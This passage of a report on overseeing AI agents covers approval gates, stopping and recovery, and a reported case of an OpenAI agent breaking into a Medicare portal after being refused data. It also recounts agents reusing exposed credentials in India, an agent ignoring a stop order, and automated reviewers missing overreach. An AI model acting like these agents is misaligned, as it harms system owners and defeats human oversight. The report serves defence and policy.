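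Taking more time helps, but people may not know when they need it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left a fault that automatic checks did not catch. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. In 79% of the failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence four or five out of five.

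A visible failure made participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Participants with more skill in the programming language tended to do better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. This suggests that a reviewer who knows invoices is a better choice than one who knows AI.

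### Making each approval count

As with requests for extra permissions, the simplest improvement is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that refuses dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. The invoice company could refuse all changes to bank details and allow small holds. If that left 15 of the 200 requests, a clerk could spend four minutes on each and finish in an hour.

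The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Agents with similar accuracy can need considerably different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 200 requests a day, that would mean about 78 reviews for the first and 59 for the second, so a trial should measure review time as well as accuracy.

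Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that approval requests restate what the user wanted, tie the approval to the exact action, show the combined consequence and keep every claim checkable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that the request should show whether anyone can undo the action. A clerk would learn much more from "Release 43 invoices worth 212,000. The bank pays at 16:00 and cannot return the money. Maria asked for one invoice" than from "Run release batch."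 According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some tools let the reviewer edit an action before approving it, so the clerk could cut the batch to one invoice.

People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to individual requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a clerk who reads one plan properly probably gives more protection than one who clicks through its 40 steps. The finance system then has to hold the agent to the approved plan.

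A second AI model can review requests without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. It let through six that the testers refused, so blocking every command that either the reviewer or the testers refused would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

The automated reviewer did less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 actions where agents had exceeded what users wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends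 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Approval matters most where there is no remedy afterwards.

| Action | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on an invoice | Release it | A late payment |
| Changed record | Put back the old value | Decisions that people based on the wrong one |
| Deleted database | Restore a backup | The loss of work done since the backup |
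| Payment | Stop it before the bank releases it | The loss, if the money has gone |
| Leaked password | Replace it | Anything that someone copied with it |
| Leaked salary list | None | Everyone who read it knows the salaries |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that restoring a system may not undo consequences outside it. Disclosure is a clear example, because deleting a published file does not remove it from the computers of people who downloaded it.

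A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. The finance system could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and payments until the end of the day, much as Railway has delayed deletions since the PocketOS case. The delay helps only if someone checks the held emails and payments before they go out.

An agent may disclose data simply because the usual way of sending it has failed. Anthropic describes an agent, used internally, that could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt. An allowlist for outbound traffic could also have blocked it if the site was not on the list.

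### Stopping the agent

Operators need a way to stop an agent that does not depend on its cooperation. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. For the invoice agent, a reliable stop has five parts:

1. Revoke its credentials, including any tokens that it passed to other agents.
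2. Cut the link at the connector or firewall. Some signed tokens work until they expire, and the agent may have found credentials that nobody knows about.
3. Shut down the agent, any agents it started and any jobs it scheduled.
4. Put dependent processes into a safe state. The payment run should pause, and a clerk should take over invoices that are due that day.
5. Save the logs and the agent's memory before anyone cleans up.

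With machinery, however, operators should bring the process to a safe state by conventional or manual control before cutting the AI's link. If an agent has closed one valve and is about to stop a pump, cutting the link may leave the pump running against the closed valve. CISA and ASD's ACSC, with their partners, want existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and to include how to bypass or replace it.

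An agent that acts every two seconds will take 450 more actions while someone spends 15 minutes looking for a manager with the authority to stop it. The person on call should therefore have that authority, and should not be blamed for a false alarm.

Some stops can be automatic. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automated reviewer stops the agent after refusing three of its actions in a row or 20 in a session, and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the program. A company can use the same rule for its own agents, with limits that suit their work.

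### Restoring what the agent changed

A backup is safe from an agent only if no credential that the agent holds or might find can be used to alter or delete it. The backups that PocketOS's agent deleted did not meet this condition. The invoice company should keep its backups under a separate account with a separate login, and set the storage to block deletion, even by an administrator, for a fixed period.

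The company has to keep backups for longer than a fault might go unnoticed. If it keeps nightly backups for 14 days and discovers after three weeks that the agent has been changing payment terms, every copy contains the wrong terms. Keeping one backup a month for a year would solve this at little cost.

Restoring the whole database from a backup would also erase the correct work clerks have done since. If the log records the value before each change, staff can reverse only the agent's changes, perhaps correcting 60 records and leaving 5,000 alone. If a clerk has since edited one of the 60, someone has to decide which value is right.

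The agent's memory may need restoring as well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the term "contamination" for a faulty state that a system keeps and uses again. If the agent has saved a mistaken note that a supplier accepts 90-day payment, it may repeat its wrong changes the day after staff correct them.

### Rehearsing the stop and the recovery

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. The invoice company should do this before the agent gets write access.

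In a useful rehearsal, a tester uses the agent's account to attempt a forbidden but harmless action on a copy of the system, without warning the staff on call. The company then measures how long the staff take to notice, how many commands get through after the order to stop, and how long it takes to restore the data and confirm that it is correct. If the plan allows one hour for recovery but recovery takes six in the rehearsal, the company has to change the plan or reduce the work that depends on the agent.

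At least one rehearsal should take place at a weekend, with staff unable to reach the person who built the agent. The company should also rehearse again whenever the agent gets a new credential, because staff cannot revoke a token that is missing from their list.

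## Responding when an AI agent enters another organisation's systems

The stopping procedure in the previous section works only for an organisation that runs the agent. An organisation can't shut down an agent that belongs to someone else, and may not know it is there. *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that even if a company bans AI tools on every employee's computer, an agent it never approved may still read its records.

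An AI agent's access to another organisation's systems depends on which interfaces the organisation leaves open to the internet and which credentials outsiders can find. Suppose a parts supplier uses no AI, but has an old stock-enquiry page and once published some code with a database password in it. Another company's agent, researching prices, could use either to get in. Closing the page and changing the password would block these routes, whatever the supplier's policy on AI.

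### The Medicare statistics portal

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Researchers look up aggregate figures on Medicare's statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened there from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

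OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. Most reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in California.

According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as saying the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it some information.

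OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or credentials, and the government called the effects minor. Services Australia checked its own logs against OpenAI's account, but the government has not published its full review, so outsiders cannot check either conclusion.

Early statements about other websites turned out to be incomplete. On 24 September Marles said the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

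### Who knew, and when

Reports differ slightly on when OpenAI learned of the breach. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) dates it to around 11 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), reporting on the parliamentary hearing, puts it in August. The tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old agent runs that followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government.

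| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia find the email | 85 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
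| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announces it | 98 |

OpenAI sent its email to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked the address once a day and did not notice the email on the day it arrived. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing on 6 October that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

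The company had other ways to reach the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email.

Services Australia was also slow to respond. It rated the impact as low and took the portal offline about 100 hours after its staff first saw the email, a period that included a weekend. It told the Australian Signals Directorate only half an hour before taking the portal offline.

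A law requiring OpenAI to notify within three days of discovery would have shortened the 84-day delay to 58 days. Fifty-five of those days passed before anyone noticed the breach, and only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened that period. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

### The CERT-In advisory

On 15 October 2026, India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cyber security agency, published an advisory about similar incidents. Several AI developers had told CERT-In that their agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material, and none of the affected organisations had noticed.

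The agents got in using credentials and connection settings that they found in application settings, public code and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. Aryan, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, quotes CERT-In's finding that agents were "re-deriving and re-using the same exposed credential in separate operations". Even if an operator deletes its agent's copy of a password, the next agent may therefore find the password again.

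The Indian Express describes two of the cases. In one, agents were working with research data from an American company and reached systems linked to an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, which had done backend work for that company. In the other, agents found an enterprise's passwords stored in plain text. An unnamed senior official told the newspaper that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which responded to it. CERT-In named no developers. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* adds that CERT-In did not disclose how many organisations or records were involved.

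The advisory also covers criminals who deliberately direct AI agents at Indian companies. CERT-In learned of these attacks through its own investigations, not from developers. Attackers went from first access to causing damage in hours, compared with several days before, and they returned within days to victims who had fixed only some of their weaknesses. An organisation that finds an agent in its systems may not know at first whether criminals sent it, and should assume they did until proven otherwise.

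### What the agent's operator should do

The operator knows what its agent did and can usually stop it, so it has to act first.

1. *Stop the agent*, along with any other agents doing the same task. CERT-In advises developers to make this automatic when an agent touches an outside system or credential without authorisation, and to give an independent person the power to end the run.
2. *Preserve the logs.* OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach in August only because it still had the records from June.
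3. *Establish what the agent read, changed and copied*, using the operator's own records. Staff should not go back into the other organisation's system to check, because that would be a second unauthorised access.
4. *Notify somebody who will read the message promptly.* A phone call to the organisation's security team, with a copy to the national cyber security agency, is safer than an email to a general inbox.
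5. *Delete the copies*, once the owner agrees that investigators no longer need them. Until then they should be locked away. Copies may also be in the agent's memory, its transcripts, and any training data made from those transcripts.

Reviewing the records can take weeks, so affected organisations should be notified before the review is finished. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, and had notified more than 100 organisations. If it had waited for the review to finish, none of them would have been notified until then. Kwon said the company now notifies people before it fully understands an incident. It also monitors training runs in real time, and it told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours.

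A short first notice can still be useful. Eurasia Review lists what such a notice should contain, and the facts of the Medicare breach fit the list easily.

| Part of the notice | Medicare example |
|---|---|
| System reached | Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| Time | About 4 to 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time |
| Way in | Instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account |
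| Data and operations | Parts of program files and settings, a list of files, one test file created |
| How the access ended | The run is over, with no sign of continuing access |
| Evidence kept | The agent's commands and the server's replies |
| Still unknown | Whether other runs reached the same server |

The exact time saves the most work, because the other organisation then knows which hour of its logs to read. The last row lets the operator send the notice early without claiming to know more than it does.

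### What the receiving organisation should do

The receiving organisation's first job is to close the way in, usually by revoking the credential or taking the exposed interface offline. Services Australia did this only after it had confirmed the flaw, four days after its staff found the email. Taking a statistics portal offline for a day as a precaution would have done little harm. A hospital could not shut down its patient records as readily, but it might be able to block one interface and leave the rest running.

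If the credential was in published code, the organisation should replace it first, since others may already have a copy. It should then delete the credential from both the code and the code's history, where earlier versions remain readable. Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents* reports that CERT-In wants organisations to treat affected systems as compromised until they are "forensically cleared", and to expect further attempts within days or weeks.

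Staff should next verify any message claiming that an AI agent has broken in, because it could be a fraud designed to make them open an attachment or hand over access. They should contact the developer through a number they find themselves, then compare the developer's account with their own logs. They should also check the logs outside the period the developer gives, because an opening that an agent found in an hour may have let in other intruders earlier.

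This comparison is possible only if the logs still exist. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had those from 18 June on 10 September. CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days, which would have preserved them for at least another 96 days.

The organisation should then tell the people and companies whose data the agent reached. In the Medicare case there were apparently no individuals to tell. A contractor like the Noida firm would probably have to inform its client, which may then have to inform its own customers. It is reasonable to say what remains uncertain and follow up later, as with the operator's notice.

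Public announcements are harder to time. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would go public first, and a Services Australia official planned to ask the company to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Keeping quiet while a flaw is open makes sense, because publicity could attract attackers. That reason became much weaker after the portal went offline on 15 September, but the public heard nothing for another nine days.

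### Defences for organisations without AI

Most of the weaknesses in the Indian cases were well known. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* lists keys in source code, forgotten test interfaces and administrative pages that did not require a second proof of identity. An obscure web address gives little protection, because an agent can try thousands of addresses. The remedies are also well known. In June, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) urged leaders to strengthen basic security and reduce their exposure.

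Retiring an old system can be better than repairing it. The Medicare portal was dated, and after the breach the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer public data site. An organisation can put data that is meant to be public on a separate server with nothing else on it.

Detecting an agent that only reads data requires different alarms from those that catch ordinary sabotage, because the agent breaks nothing. If a service account usually reads 200 records a day, 5,000 reads in an hour should trigger an alert. An organisation can also plant a false credential that opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. This works well for catching agents, because an agent that searches public code for keys is likely to try any it finds. Eurasia Review suggests a useful exercise in which defenders deliberately misuse one of their own service credentials,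 then measure how many records it reaches and whether anyone notices.

Such defences will not catch everything, but they can work even against a fast intruder. Eurasia Review cites a criminal campaign in September that used AI to break into print-management software at 395 organisations. At one American school the attacker took control of the network in seven minutes, but elsewhere a web firewall blocked an attempt.

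### Notification periods and whom they bind

Many laws require organisations to report breaches, but they mostly place the duty on whoever holds the data.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for personal data, to its data-protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| Australian Privacy Act | The organisation holding personal information, to the privacy regulator and the people affected | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable |
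| Australian critical infrastructure law | The operator of a listed asset, to the government | 12 hours for a significant impact, 72 hours for a lesser one |
| Indian cyber security rules | Indian organisations, to CERT-In | 6 hours after noticing |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Usually 15 days at most, once these rules take effect |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |

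None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. The data-protection laws cover personal data, and nobody found that the agent had read any. The Californian law requires developers to report only grave incidents, such as those involving deaths or a greater risk of catastrophe, and the reports go to the state rather than the victim. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify.

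If the 72-hour period had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, its notice would have been due on 15 August. A 15-day period would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the email.

Most reporting periods begin only when somebody becomes aware of the breach. The Indian organisations had six hours to report after noticing a breach, but they noticed nothing, so the period did not begin until someone told them. The developers knew and chose to report. A duty on the agent's operator would fill this gap, because the operator is often the only party with evidence. According to JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, CERT-In has the power to require reports of unauthorised access, although enforcing this against a foreign developer could be difficult.

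### Does an agent's act fit a computer-misuse offence?

Legislators wrote computer-misuse offences with human intruders in mind. The Australian offence that lawyers have mentioned in the Medicare case is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. A prosecutor must prove that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot legally have intent or knowledge. The prosecutor would have to attribute both to a person or to the company, which Hattie thinks would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

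The OpenAI employee who set the task wanted figures on medical spending, and nothing published suggests that they wanted the agent to break in. An Australian court can still find a company at fault if its culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, and some OpenAI staff had known since May that agents were getting around their limits. But being aware of that risk falls short of knowing about a particular unauthorised access.

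Supporters of prosecution think this is too lenient on companies. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, argues that Australia should prosecute OpenAI and hold its officers to account, and that disconnecting the computer from the internet would have prevented the breach. It would have, but this agent needed a connection because its task was internet research. It would be fairer to judge OpenAI's care by whether it limited the agent to ordinary page requests and watched for anything else.

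Another option is an offence that does not depend on intent. The government's review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A court would then examine the company's precautions. The offence's scope would depend on what counts as reasonable and how serious the harm has to be. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the Medicare breach would have broken the proposed laws.

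### Negligence, contracts and exposed passwords

A claim for negligence does not require intent either. The claimant generally has to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee such an intrusion. Damage is harder to prove, because courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses when the parties had no prior relationship, and Services Australia lost only staff time and the use of a portal. A company whose customers left after an agent read their records might have a stronger claim.

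Contracts can settle some of this in advance, but only between the parties who sign them. The Noida firm worked for an American company, whose data the AI agents were using. Any contract between the American company and the AI developer could have limited the agents to named systems, required notice within a day and made the developer pay for any investigation. The Noida firm would probably have no direct claim under that contract, so it would need similar promises from its client. Services Australia had no comparable chain of contracts to rely on.

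If an organisation publishes a password by accident, that does not give anyone permission to use it, so an operator whose AI agent uses the password is still responsible for what the agent does. But the mistake can reduce the damages a court awards, and the organisation may have broken its own duty to protect the people whose data it held. The mistake can also make a prosecution harder, because the Australian offence covers only data behind some form of access control and may not apply if the data had none.

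Under India's Information Technology Act, someone who accesses a computer without its owner's permission can be liable to pay compensation, but the access is a crime only if it was dishonest or fraudulent. The Act refers to a "person", so a court would have to decide whether an agent's act counts as its operator's.

The Medicare agent's access is harder to excuse than that of the agents in India, because the portal had refused it information before it found another way in. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". In the Indian cases, the agents used keys that the owners had left exposed, and CERT-In still concluded that the agents had exceeded their authorisation. It is reasonable to hold both organisations partly responsible, the operator for letting its agent use the key and the owner for leaving it exposed.

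### Inquiries and outcomes to December 2026

OpenAI's position changed under pressure. In early September, it confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site (Fortune, 2026). It then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). On 29 September, it apologised for the Medicare breach and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). A week later, Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sound, but it was awkward for OpenAI to give it so soon after its own agent had broken into an Australian website.

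Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. It too would welcome mandatory reporting, and said it would notify the authorities within days even without a requirement.

The prospect of criminal charges faded. In September, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be charged (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police later told parliament it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current law, but no court or official review has published such a finding.

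On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. Under one, the government would consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and under another it would explore legal protection for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. The wording is cautious, and the government has not said how long the reporting period would be. It also plans a regulator that can penalise companies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

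Protecting developers who report incidents promptly would make them less afraid to admit mistakes, but it could also leave a victim without the evidence it needs to claim compensation. Parliament could avoid this by restricting how regulators use a report while still giving the affected organisation everything the developer knows about that organisation's systems. Confidential reports also have an advantage over compulsory publication, which might reveal a flaw before its owner has repaired it.

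The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would have the skills to investigate serious AI incidents. It is also unclear who would have those skills in the organisations that receive the notices. Even a three-day deadline for developers would not help much if the notice then sits in an inbox. The review also recommended clearer rules on how quickly government agencies must pass such reports on.
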